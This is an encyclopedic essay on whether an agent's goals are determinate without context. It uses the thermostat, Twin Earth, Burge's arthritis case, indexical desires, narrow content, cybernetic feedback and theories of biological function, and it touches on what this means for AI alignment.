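# Whether an agent's goals are well defined without a specified context

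## What the question asks

In artificial intelligence and philosophy, an agent is a system that people describe as choosing actions in an environment to bring something about. Its goal is whatever they say it is trying to bring about. Both words apply to people, animals and computer programs, and writers on the subject have often applied them to a simpler case, the household thermostat. Its switch turns the heater on when the temperature sensor reads below the number on the dial, and off when the reading climbs back. With the dial at 20 degrees, most people would say that the thermostat's goal is a room at 20 degrees.

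The goal might equally be a sensor reading of 20, since the sensor is the device's only contact with the room. Or it might be just a switch that is closed whenever the reading is low, which is all the device achieves without the heater. It is also unclear whether the heater is part of the thermostat or its surroundings. None of this matters on an ordinary evening, because the room temperature, reading and switch change together and every answer predicts the same behaviour.

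Whether a thermostat's goal concerns the room or only the air touching its sensor makes a difference when somebody moves the sensor. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), the computer scientist John McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn the owner not to leave the control on a cold window sill because it will "think" that the entire room is cold and overheat the bed. McCarthy defends this wording because it helps people to use the blanket, and he allows such a thermostat exactly three possible beliefs: that the room is too hot, too cold, or OK. Ascribing these beliefs already assumes that the goal is about the room. If the control's beliefs are about the room, it is mistaken on the window sill, but if they are about the air touching the sensor, it is right and the owner has put it in the wrong place. The two accounts differ only over the referent,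 the thing in the world that a belief or a goal is about. The mechanism works identically on both, so opening the case would not show which is correct.

Researchers also disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal at all. *Agents and Devices* (2018) treats it as a borderline case, because describing it as a reactive device (start heating if the temperature is too low) is about as simple as describing it as an agent (keep the temperature close to the command). *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says it is not an agent, because it compares the temperature with a setpoint without appraising what is significant. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that an observer can read a goal of 20 degrees even into a broken thermostat whose output never changes from 20. None of these papers disputes how a thermostat works. Perhaps that means there is no further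 fact to find, or perhaps some of these definitions are worse than others.

### Two claims and why they are separate

The thermostat example raises two doubts that are easy to confuse, because under both, a goal is not a component of the machine like the dial or the switch. Context-dependence is the claim that what a system's goal is about depends on both the system and something outside it, regardless of who is observing. Observer-dependence is the claim that the system has no definite goal until someone chooses how to describe it.

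Something can depend on context without depending on the observer, as weight does. A ten-kilogram stone weighs about 98 newtons on Earth and about 37 on Mars, but two people who weigh it on Mars with good scales will get the same result.

In the reverse case, the surroundings make no difference, but the question is still incomplete. The German logician Gottlob Frege gives an example in his *Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), in a passage reprinted in a philosophy seminar handout, *Early Arguments from Grundlagen* (2025). Frege observes that someone given a stone and asked for its weight knows what to find, but someone given a pile of playing cards and asked for its number does not, because they can't tell whether to count cards or packs. A full pack is one pack, four suits or 52 cards, and the same choice would remain if the pack were on Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob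 Frege* uses the example of a body of soldiers that is 1 army, 5 divisions, 20 regiments or 100 companies. "How many?" has no answer until someone supplies the concept to count by.

Frege still considered numbers objective. People choose which part of the Earth's water to call the North Sea, but that doesn't make the sea any less objective. Once someone asks for the number of cards, 52 is right and 51 is wrong. Likewise, even if goals were proved to depend on a description, it would not follow that any description will do. Some choices of description are harmless because a fixed rule converts one into the other, as in the handout's example of a thing that weighs both 1 kilogram and 2.2 pounds. No such rule converts "a room at 20 degrees" into "a reading of 20", because a sensor on the window sill can read well below 20 when the room is at 20.

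Goals might therefore be context-dependent, observer-dependent, both or neither, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. An experiment in which a system pursues different things in different surroundings provides evidence about context-dependence, but it doesn't show whether the system had any goal apart from the experimenter's way of describing it.

Vagueness is a separate issue. "A comfortable room" is a vague goal because nobody can name the exact temperature at which comfort stops. A manufacturer could fix that by writing "between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees" and still not have said whether the figure applies to the room or to the sensor. A change of mind is also a separate issue. A householder who turns the dial down to 18 at bedtime replaces one setting with another that is equally definite, whereas the problem with the blanket control arises at a single moment, while the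 setting stays the same. Ignorance is harder to distinguish from the two claims. If observers cannot tell from a system's behaviour which of two goals it has, there may still be a fact that they are missing, and showing that there is none takes a further argument.

### Policies, rewards and utilities

Much of the dispute depends on how people write goals down. *Values*, an introductory page on the theory of agents, describes an agent with two actions. Going left leaves the world unchanged, while going right leads to something either good or bad. A preference ordering ranks the good outcome first, the unchanged world second and the bad outcome last. This ranking alone doesn't determine whether the risk of going right is worth taking.

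A utility function determines whether to go right by assigning a number to each whole outcome. Suppose the numbers are 10 for the good outcome, 0 for no change and −20 for the bad one, and let p be the probability that going right turns out well. The expected utility of going right is then 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, which is positive when p is above two thirds. If the bad outcome is −40 instead, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but going right has positive expected utility only when p is above four fifths. A reward function assigns numbers to single steps. If the good outcome lasts for ten steps, a reward of 1 at each step also adds up to 10.

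A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "Go right if p is above two thirds, otherwise go left" is a policy. It contains no measure of good or bad, and the utilities 10, 0 and −20 produce it just as well as 1, 0 and −2 do. The thermostat's wiring amounts to a policy too, and anyone can work out that policy by inspecting the wiring. It is harder to infer what a policy is for.

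Some definitions avoid that step by giving the agent its goal from outside, so nobody has to guess what it is. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | h; ψ), which takes the history so far, h, and a goal, ψ, and gives an action, a. The optimal agent is the policy that maximises the probability of achieving ψ, for every goal ψ in a stated set. A bounded agent may fall short of that by a limited margin, on goals up to a certain depth. Both definitions hold only for a given environment, and a policy that meets the standard in one environment may fail it in another.

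### What "context" can mean

"It depends on the context" can mean at least four things. In the window sill example, the context is the physical surroundings. The link between the sensor and the room changes, while the control and its setting stay the same. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined giving a thermostat ever more sensors and controls, and argued that these richer connections to the world narrow down what its states can be about. It is therefore uncertain how much the window sill example shows about more complicated machines.

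Context can also mean the agent's world model, its internal account of what exists and what follows from its actions. Simple treatments define a utility function over complete states of the world, but no agent represents the complete world. *Values* stresses that an agent's values must therefore refer to items in its model, which is a compressed and probably lossy version of the world. McCarthy's article describes a luxury climate controller, imaginary in 1983, that knows each family member's preferences and detects who is in the room. An uncomfortable occupant might suspect that the controller has confused him with Grandpa, who is out. Whether the controller's goal is then the occupant's comfort or Grandpa's depends on how its model picks out people, and a controller with no people in its model could have neither goal. Learning adds a difficulty, because a revised model may no longer contain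 the items that the old values referred to. Defining values directly over observations avoids these problems, as when the thermostat is interpreted as aiming at a sensor reading of 20. *Values* accepts this option as consistent but regards it as an impoverished kind of value.

Third, people leave the range of situations unstated. *Discovering Agents* (2022) considers a heater that someone alters so that it cools the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so in a cold room it keeps turning the heater on and makes the room colder. The claim that the thermostat steers the room towards 20 degrees therefore holds only over a range of situations that excludes the altered heater. The definition in *Discovering Agents* requires an agent to adapt to changes of this kind, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is one, because designers who knew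 about the altered heater would probably have built a different thermostat. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The training process counts as an agent, but the trained policy, once frozen, generally does not.

That verdict depends on the boundary drawn around the agent, the last of the four. If the boundary encloses only the sensor and switch, the thermostat's action is to close a circuit. If it also encloses the heater, the action is to give off heat. If it encloses the room as well, the system keeps its own interior at 20 degrees, much as a mammal regulates its body temperature. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may belong with the person or with the things the person is dealing with. They cite a similar case inside a computer, where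 an observer can count a whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal.

The boundary is also where the two claims are hardest to tell apart. If some fact about the system fixes its boundary, as a membrane arguably does for a cell, the boundary is part of the context. If observers are free to choose the boundary, a goal that varies with it is observer-dependent. Abel and colleagues take the second view and treat the boundary as part of what they call a frame, the set of choices an observer makes before calling something an agent. Their examples show that several boundaries are often reasonable, but one of them could still be better than the rest.

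### Agents inside a larger system

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) gives a working definition of an agent as an entity that sits within a strictly larger system and is distinguished from other entities by perception, action and goal-directedness. A soap bubble, for example, is an entity but not an agent. Biehl starts from a rough consensus, reported by Barandiaran and colleagues in 2009, that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a specific environment. He replaces the environment with a larger system. This excludes no cases, because an agent and its environment together make up such a system, and it makes clear that something always exists outside the agent.

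By this definition, an agent must have surroundings, but its goals might still not depend on them. A passenger, for example, must be in or on a vehicle, but the passenger's blood group has nothing to do with the vehicle. Biehl's definition does not settle whether an agent's goals are purely internal in the same way. He offers no account of goal-directedness, and he notes that the definition allows any agent to have any goal, whereas stricter definitions require goals that are in some way the agent's own, such as its survival.

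The larger system causes trouble even for an agent whose goal is beyond dispute. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a man playing a video game with a robot that is part of the world it acts on. The player stands outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to results. He can then choose by finding the input with the best result, written arg max f(a). The robot has no such function, because its choice is itself a fact about the world. Suppose it can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, then the probability that it takes the five is zero. The expected value of taking the five, calculated in the usual way as a conditional expectation, is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the robot cannot compare it with the value of taking the ten.

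Demski and Garrabrant also describe a robot and a copy of it with the same program and past experience. Whether the robot should reason as if it controlled one body or two depends on whether it counts the copy as part of itself. The best action may differ between the two cases even if the utility function is the same.

### Why alignment needs an answer

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, want to specify goals, detect them, and use them to predict what a system will do in new situations. Specifying a goal raises the problem of context-dependence, because an engineer who wants warm rooms can reward only what some instrument registers. *Values* describes alignment as a problem about two agents, a human and an AI, whose values must be sufficiently similar although their world models are sure to differ. Detecting a goal more often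 raises the problem of observer-dependence. Two auditors who apply the definition in *Discovering Agents* to the same reinforcement learner could reach opposite verdicts without either measuring wrongly, if one examines the frozen policy and the other includes the training that produced it. The practical stakes are highest for prediction. A list of past behaviour covers only situations that somebody has already observed, and people ascribe a goal in order to predict behaviour in the others. In those other situations the room, the reading and the switch may no longer coincide, and a tester who has watched a system only where they do has no grounds yet for preferring one prediction to another.

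## Thought experiments about what a goal refers to

Moving a thermostat to a window sill changes the air around its sensor, so the device receives a different input. Philosophers have constructed stricter cases in which the input also stays the same. They imagine two internally identical agents in different surroundings and ask whether both want the same thing. If they do not, examining an agent's internal state alone cannot determine what its goal is about.

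### Water on two planets

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He was attacking two assumptions. One is that knowing what a word means consists in being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both hold, two people in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things. Putnam counts as psychological states here only what he calls narrow states, which do not presuppose that anyone besides the subject exists. Ordinary jealousy is not a narrow state, because being jealous of a rival requires that the rival exist.

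Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes, seas and rain tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth at that time, and his twin on Twin Earth has the same appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Putnam concludes that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless applies to H₂O and his twin's applies to XYZ, although their scientists would need about fifty years to find this out.

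His reason is based on how people introduce such words. Someone points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water, intending the word to cover anything that is the same liquid as most of what local speakers call water. It may take any amount of research to establish whether two samples are the same liquid. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker withdraws the definition, which shows that the glass was only a means of pointing to a kind of liquid.

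The argument also applies to desire. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* reports the philosopher Tyler Burge's conclusion that two people's beliefs and desires can differ in content even if their internal states are the same, provided those states are described without saying what they are about. Suppose Oscar and his twin both want a glass of water, and each is given a glass of XYZ. Both drink it, stop being thirsty and notice nothing odd, but only the twin has got what he wanted. The two men are the same internally and only the chemistry of their planets differs, so the context that fixes the goal here is their physical surroundings.

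Twin Earth does not show that every goal depends on surroundings. If Oscar only wants to stop being thirsty, either liquid will do, and his twin has the same goal, much as a thermostat could have the goal of a sensor reading of 20 in any room. The thought experiment applies to goals that concern a kind of thing and not just its effects on the agent. People have such goals. Putnam observes that most people care that a gold wedding ring is really gold and does not just look it.

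The simplest version, which involves no chemistry, opens *Other Bodies*, a later paper by Burge. A man called Alfred believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. Replacing the apple with one that looks identical but is rotten inside would leave Alfred's dispositions and experiences unchanged, but his belief would be about a different apple. Burge considers this fairly uncontroversial. If Alfred also wants to eat the apple in front of him, the replacement changes which apple he must eat to satisfy that desire.

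These cases leave it unclear how long an agent has to be somewhere before the surroundings affect what its goals refer to. If somebody carried Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, his first request for water would presumably still be a request for H₂O. After he had spent thirty years drinking XYZ and pointing at it, it would be much harder to believe that he was still asking for H₂O, even if he had never noticed a change. Sorgiovanni (2015) argues that, on Burge's view of content, moving a person slowly between contexts in this way can undermine self-knowledge. Oscar would describe his goal in the same words before and after. Some philosophers look further back than one lifetime and hold that evolutionary history fixes the content.

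### When other speakers settle the content

Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of each is just that of a common deciduous tree. But if he orders an elm for his garden and the nursery delivers a beech, the nursery has made a mistake. Putnam explains this by a division of linguistic labour. Most people who use words like "gold" or "elm" cannot reliably identify the things they name, and they rely on others who can. If the words "elm" and "beech" were switched on Twin Earth, his duplicate there would be ordering a beech when he asked for an "elm". This case avoids a technical problem with the first one, in which Oscar and his twin could not be exact physical duplicates because a human body is more than half water.

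Burge (1979) developed the social version much further in *Individualism and the mental*. He describes a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it in his wrists and fingers for years. The patient also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor about this fear. The doctor replies that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

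Burge then imagines the same man in a different community, where physicians, lexicographers and informed laypeople also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in the man's thigh. His physical history, diseases, pains, inner speech, and the words he has heard and spoken are all the same as before. Burge concludes that this man has no beliefs or fears about arthritis, because neither "arthritis" nor any other word he knows means arthritis. Only other people's use of the word differs between the two cases, so the context here is the linguistic community.

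The thought experiment also works with a wish in place of the fear. Suppose the patient wants to be free of what he calls arthritis, and a drug cures his joints but not his thigh. In the actual community his wish comes true, because the trouble in his thigh was never arthritis, but in the imagined community it doesn't, because the word there also covers the trouble in his thigh. He is equally disappointed in both, since he also wants his thigh to stop hurting, and that wish is the same however his community defines "arthritis".

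The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* defines anti-individualism as the general thesis that the natures of most representational mental states depend on things that the individual's own body and other characteristics do not determine. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Foundations of Mind*, the contents of these states are in the head, but external reality partly determines which contents they are. In the same way, a coin can be in someone's pocket although it is legal tender only because of a law passed elsewhere. The review makes this point on Burge's behalf to correct Putnam, whose slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" encouraged people to misread the thesis as a claim about where goals are.

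### Goals about oneself

Two agents can want different things even when they share a planet, a language and a room. Putnam notes that when he and his duplicate each think "I have a headache", the word "I" refers to a different person in each thought, although their concepts of themselves need not differ. The same is true of a wish to survive. If both men are in the water beside a lifeboat with one free seat, each wants "that I survive", and their wishes conflict because "I" refers to a different man in each. If the outcome in which the first man lives has utility 1 for him, it has utility 0 for his duplicate, and these values are reversed for the outcome in which the duplicate lives.

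John Perry and David Lewis made attitudes of this kind a subject in their own right in 1979. Perry described a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the customer with the torn sack to tell him he is making a mess, until he realises that the sack is his own. He wanted the culprit's sack to be fixed all along, but he straightens his own only when he thinks "I am the one". Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. A complete description of the world does not include that information. Lewis concluded that the objects of attitudes are properties that people ascribe to themselves, such as the property of surviving, rather than propositions about the world.

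In these cases, only the agent's own place in the surroundings varies. The agent's boundary, meaning what it counts as part of itself, also matters. The robot in Demski and Garrabrant's example may or may not count its copy as part of itself. If it does, it could satisfy the goal "that I survive" through either body and would have no reason to fight over the seat.

### Narrow content

Oscar and his twin clearly have something in common, since both walk to the well when they are thirsty, and a psychologist can explain the walk without knowing any chemistry. Defenders of narrow content, such as Jerry Fodor, therefore divide content into a wide part, which includes H₂O or XYZ and varies with the surroundings, and a narrow part, which the twins share. Philosophers commonly model the narrow part as a function f from surroundings to referents, so that f(Earth) = H₂O and f(Twin Earth) = XYZ. For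 "I", the function maps each thinker to himself.

Context could enter such a goal through the surroundings of the person who has it or through the surroundings in which the outcome occurs. On Putnam's theory, the person's surroundings fix what the goal refers to, and the referent stays the same when we judge whether a distant outcome would satisfy the goal. Suppose Oscar wants his grandchildren to have water, and a company plans to fill the Earth's lakes with XYZ before they are born. Putnam holds that something in any possible world is water only if it is the same liquid as the stuff that people point to in the actual world. He says the same of other times and places, so by his account the grandchildren would have no water. He rejects the theory that "water" has a "constant relative meaning", on which something is water in a given world if it is the same liquid as the stuff that people point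 to in that world. If a theory like that applied to times and places, XYZ would count as water for the grandchildren, and the plan would not threaten Oscar's wish.

If a goal has to determine which outcomes satisfy it, then narrow content does not provide a context-free goal. Someone who knows only f and sees Oscar holding a glass of H₂O cannot tell whether he has what he wanted without also knowing which planet he comes from. The function f specifies exactly how the answer depends on his planet. Assigning utilities to pairs of a world and a person in it does not remove the dependence on context. The two men beside the lifeboat then share one utility function, but it does not rank who should get the seat until someone specifies which man is asking.

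Narrow content could still be useful in the way that mass is. A stone's weight varies from planet to planet, but anyone who knows its mass, which stays the same, can calculate its weight on any of them. Similarly, anyone who knew an agent's function f could work out what the agent would want in surroundings it had never visited. Someone who knew only that Oscar wants H₂O could not work out what a duplicate raised on Twin Earth would want.

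The trouble is that nobody can read f off as easily as mass. It needs a value for every possible environment, including planets with two watery liquids or none, and nothing in Oscar's life settles most of these. The elm makes it harder. Since Putnam's concepts of elm and beech are the same, the functions for the two words can differ only by mentioning the words themselves, as in "whatever experts around here call 'elm'". That is an odd thing for a gardener to want. It also brings the community back in as an input. (A neighbouring difficulty, the pointers problem, arises when what an agent values is an item in a world model that may change.)

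### Values as parts of larger wholes

Smith (2015) makes a parallel claim about what makes things worth wanting. He argues in *Values in Contexts* that values exist only as inseparable parts of wider wholes. He draws on the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who used "requiredness" to describe how a situation can call for something. Requiredness exists only among things that fit or fail to fit each other in a context. It points from one part of the context to another and varies in intensity. For example, the earlier notes of an unfinished tune call for a particular last note, but that note completes nothing when played alone.

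Smith finds the wholes he needs in the work of another psychologist, Roger Barker, who studied "behaviour settings" such as a school class, an early morning swim or a meeting of the Rotary Club. Each combines people behaving in certain ways with physical things such as chairs and walls. According to Smith, behaviour counts as an attempt, a success or a failure only in relation to such settings. Someone who talks for twenty minutes without a break at a Rotary meeting succeeds if he is the speaker, but fails if he is the chairman who is supposed to introduce the speaker.

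Barker insisted that such settings are natural units "in no way imposed by an investigator". He was asserting context-dependence without observer-dependence. Smith concedes that nothing physical separates a setting from its neighbours and that its significance is purely psychological. But that psychology belongs to the people taking part, so a visiting researcher who describes a shop differently does not change when it closes.

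Smith's theory is weaker evidence about goals than Twin Earth is, because he does not hold the agent's internal state fixed. He quotes a summary of Barker's work according to which a person has many degrees of liberality and many moralities, depending on the setting. But settings may cause people to want different things, as bedtime causes a householder to turn down the dial, without determining what any of those wants is about.

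Smith also discusses a story in which the two kinds of context differ. In a snowstorm, a man rides across what he takes to be a plain, reaches an inn, and drops dead when the landlord tells him that he has just crossed the frozen Lake Constance. The psychologist Kurt Koffka held that, for psychology, the man's behaviour was riding over a plain. Smith objects that views like this leave people with no shared physical environment. Both have a point. The rider's world model explains why he rode so calmly, but the ice was part of his surroundings, and he would have drowned if it had broken, whatever he believed he was crossing.

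Smith adds that his theory does not specify what is good or bad. He allows that people can sincerely believe they are acting morally and be wrong, even in a context that outwardly looks the same as one where similar beliefs are true.

### The open place in "ought"

Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, hold that the word "ought" is incomplete until the context of utterance supplies a body of information and a standard or end. For example, the remark that a killer ought to have used a silencer may well be true relative to the killer's own ends. Someone who replies that he ought not to have killed at all is applying a moral standard instead. Björnsson and Finlay suspect that much of their defence extends to other normative terms. "Good" is an obvious candidate, since a good knife for a surgeon is a poor one for spreading butter.

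Defenders of contextualism answer the objection that it abolishes disagreement. Suppose ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is rising. A rescuer thinks the two shafts are equally likely and has enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. The expected number of survivors is 5 if he blocks either shaft (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) and 9 if he blocks neither, so he concludes that he ought to block neither. Then a physicist who knows the miners are in A tells him that he ought to block A. If each "ought" is relative to the speaker's information, both statements are true, and the physicist has not corrected him.

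Björnsson and Finlay reply that the rescuer's basic concern was to protect the miners' lives, not the truth of a sentence about what he ought to do, and the physicist's information helps him protect them. When she says "No, you ought to block A", she rejects his decision and assesses the claim that matters now instead of the one he made. People often answer this way. If someone says "I was told that Sally stole the money", the natural reply is "Yes, that's true, she did", which is about the theft and not about what anyone was told.

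Björnsson and Finlay treat moral standards similarly. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to report the runaway slave Jim, and modern readers deny it. Even if Huck's "ought" is relative to his standard and the readers' to theirs, the two judgements favour opposite actions, and Björnsson and Finlay count this as a real disagreement about what to do. A drawback of this reply is that a reader who says "that's false" need not be judging what Huck actually asserted, but they argue that the rival theories need similar complications.

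In the mine example, the physicist's arrival changes what the rescuer ought to do but not his goal, and the reply works only because the goal stays the same. Contextualism about "ought" therefore implies that the word is incomplete without a goal or standard, but it leaves open whether the goal itself needs anything further.

### Judgements about cases

The evidence from Oscar and the arthritis patient consists entirely of judgements about what someone in an imaginary situation wants or believes, and philosophers dispute these judgements. McKinsey contends in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that Burge's argument shows much less than its proponents claim. He counts among them both externalists, who hold that content depends on surroundings, and internalists, who look for a kind of content that does not. The patient may instead have a private concept that covers his thigh, which would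 make his belief true in both communities. The best evidence against this is that he accepts the doctor's correction. But the disposition to defer is his own, and he has it in both communities. An agent without it might have goals that no community's definitions could affect, so the social cases are a poor guide to simple machines. The apple case is a safer guide because it relies only on the agent being in contact with one object and not another.

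None of these cases supports observer-dependence. Putnam imagines a spaceship crew from Earth who at first suppose that "water" has the same meaning on both planets, then learn the chemistry and report that on Twin Earth it means XYZ. A crew travelling the other way makes the corresponding correction. The two crews start with different languages and different mistakes but end up agreeing about what each twin refers to, just as two people with accurate scales would agree about a stone's weight on Mars. But the case presupposes that Oscar has a desire and concerns only what the desire is for, so it isn't evidence that desires exist independently of anyone's description.

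What counts as "the same liquid" may still depend on a choice. Putnam explains the relation as sharing the important physical properties, and people with different purposes might disagree about which properties are important. He discusses a similar case, in which a piece of metal passed every test for gold in Archimedes' day but fails modern ones. Putnam holds that Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, and that we can say so using the best theory available. A committed antirealist, who thinks that truth makes sense only within a theory, will reject the question of what the Greek word really applied to. Putnam responds by imagining that we show Archimedes experiments in which the metal behaves unlike the rest of his gold, perhaps by separating into two metals when it melts. He thinks Archimedes would eventually have agreed that it might not be gold. This response relies on Archimedes'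 ability to recognise his own mistake, so it can't settle whether a thermostat on a window sill is measuring the wrong air.

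## Philosophical accounts of where purposes come from

Oscar clearly wants something, but we can't assume the same of a thermostat or a frog, and philosophers disagree about what gives such things a purpose. One way to compare their accounts is to ask what a system needs in order to have a purpose, and whether an observer has to supply it. Some accounts are about goals, which belong to a whole system, and others are about functions, which belong to parts. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, although the heart isn't trying to do anything.

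### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow study an object only through its inputs and outputs and ignore how it is built. They call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully but a clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose, because the clock's hands are not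 moving towards any final condition.

A target-seeking torpedo works by negative feedback, as a thermostat does. Signals from the target show how far off course the torpedo is, and the steering acts to reduce the error. If the correction is badly damped, a machine that chases a moving light will swing past it, swing back too far and eventually miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. Such a system has a goal that it fails to reach, so its goal can't be wherever it ends up.

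"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is unclear about whether purpose needs an observer. The words "may be interpreted" suggest that it does, and Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this wording is vague. But they also call the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact and describe a target-seeking torpedo as intrinsically purposeful.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines a goal as a final condition in which a behaving object reaches a definite correlation with another object or event. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that these terms are too vague. The paper defines behaviour so broadly that a perfectly still object is behaving if other things move around it, and things are correlated, in the ordinary sense, whenever they stand in some mutual relation. By that standard,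 a tile that slides off a roof has a goal, since it ends up in a definite relation to the pavement. A stricter definition could list which final conditions count as goals, but Taylor doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly introducing human purposes. For example, a torpedo that misses a ship and sinks reaches a definite relation to the seabed, yet people call the ship its goal, perhaps only because the crew that fired it wanted to sink the ship.

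In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener responded to Taylor, who had objected to almost everything in their essay. They described a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down, and asked whether our analysis should change if mechanical controls were steering instead of a person. An onlooker would have the same evidence in both cases, but the conclusion it supports might be true of the driver and false of the machine. The example therefore shows more about how people detect purposes than about what purposes are.

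Wimsatt observes in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that objections like Taylor's mainly target the assumption that a system is a black box. Examining the mechanism inside would show which quantity it compares with its setting, which in a thermostat is the sensor reading. Feedback can therefore give a thermostat a goal without an observer's help, but that goal is a sensor reading of 20, and something else has to explain how it concerns the temperature of the room.

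Tests based on behaviour alone also count too many things as goal-directed. The philosopher Ernest Nagel relied on two signs of a goal, persistence and plasticity. Behaviour is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances, and plastic if the system can reach the same state from different starting points or by different routes. For example, the kidneys and muscles of mammals keep the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. Bedau objects in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl passes both tests. It rolls back to the bottom from wherever someone pushes it, but nobody thinks it is trying to get there.

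Nagel hoped to exclude the marble by requiring that several independent variables govern the system. Bedau responds with pendulums that meet this requirement but seem no more purposeful than an ordinary one. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, so both gravity and temperature govern its swing. To meet a stricter requirement that the variables be forces that restore the system, he puts a magnet under a steel bob, which then returns to rest under both gravity and magnetism. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes this pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood.

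A defender of Nagel could say that the marble has no goal because nobody cares where it ends up. Bedau rejects this because goal-directed systems would then not exist without humans, undiscovered organisms would have no goals, and anyone who took an interest in the marble would give it a goal. He thinks the systems theorists went wrong by trying to define goals without mentioning value. His objections defeat the idea that a goal requires someone's actual interest. They are weaker against the idea that a goal is relative to a description, since a description can fit an organism nobody has discovered, just as Frege's pack has 52 cards even if nobody counts them.

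### Roles and assigned functions

In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) argues that a biological part has a function only relative to a particular analysis of a larger system, much as the word "dog" is a subject or an object only in a sentence. The part's function is a capacity that helps to explain what the system can do. The heart's function is to pump if the analysis explains how the body transports nutrients, but to thump if it explains the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope. Cummins could call the analysis of the sounds trivial, because it explains so little, but not false.

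A part has a function only once an observer has drawn the boundary of the containing system and chosen which of its capacities to explain. Anatomy then determines what the function is. A mechanical pump that keeps a patient alive has the same role in circulation as the heart it replaces, although the two have almost nothing else in common.

This account has difficulty explaining malfunction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. If a part's functions are capacities it actually has, a heart that can no longer pump does not have the function of pumping, so it isn't failing at anything. Some defenders reply that biology can do without a notion of malfunction. Others say that a malfunctioning part is a statistically unusual one, which seems to imply that a heart defect would stop being a defect if enough people had it.

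John Searle argues in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that functions depend on the observer. On his account, the heart causes blood to circulate whatever anyone thinks, but calling this its function adds a judgement about the value of survival. In his example, people who valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else would say that the heart's function was to thump and that louder hearts were better, even if they understood its anatomy correctly.

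Searle argues that the functions of hearts and thermostats depend on observers, but he does not extend this to the desires of conscious beings. A thirsty woman wants a drink whether or not anyone describes her that way. He needs an exception like this because people assign functions on purpose. If their own purposes existed only because someone had assigned them, that assigner's purposes would need another assigner, and so on without end.

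Something can also be relative to an organism without being relative to an observer. In *Agency, goals, and perspective*, the philosopher of science Cory Lewis reports a talk by Denis Walsh, who holds that facts about good and bad are objective but exist only in the relation between an organism and its setting. Chocolate is bad for dogs because of its chemistry and their physiology, whatever their owners think. Lewis compares such facts to maps. A cycling map shows hills and a subway map does not, but either can be wrong. The comparison is misleading in one respect because, unlike the choice of what to show on a cycling map, what poisons a dog does not depend on anyone's interests.

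Searle could answer that chemistry explains the damage to the dog's body, and that people call the damage "bad" because they want the dog to live. Walsh would have to say that living is the dog's own goal and explain what makes it so.

### Purposes from history

Many philosophers of biology explain a trait's purpose by its history. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, the biologist Ayala (1970) argued that natural selection, though mechanistic, accounts for structures directed to ends. The philosopher Larry Wright turned this idea into a definition. He proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X being there, and X is there because it results in Z. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts.

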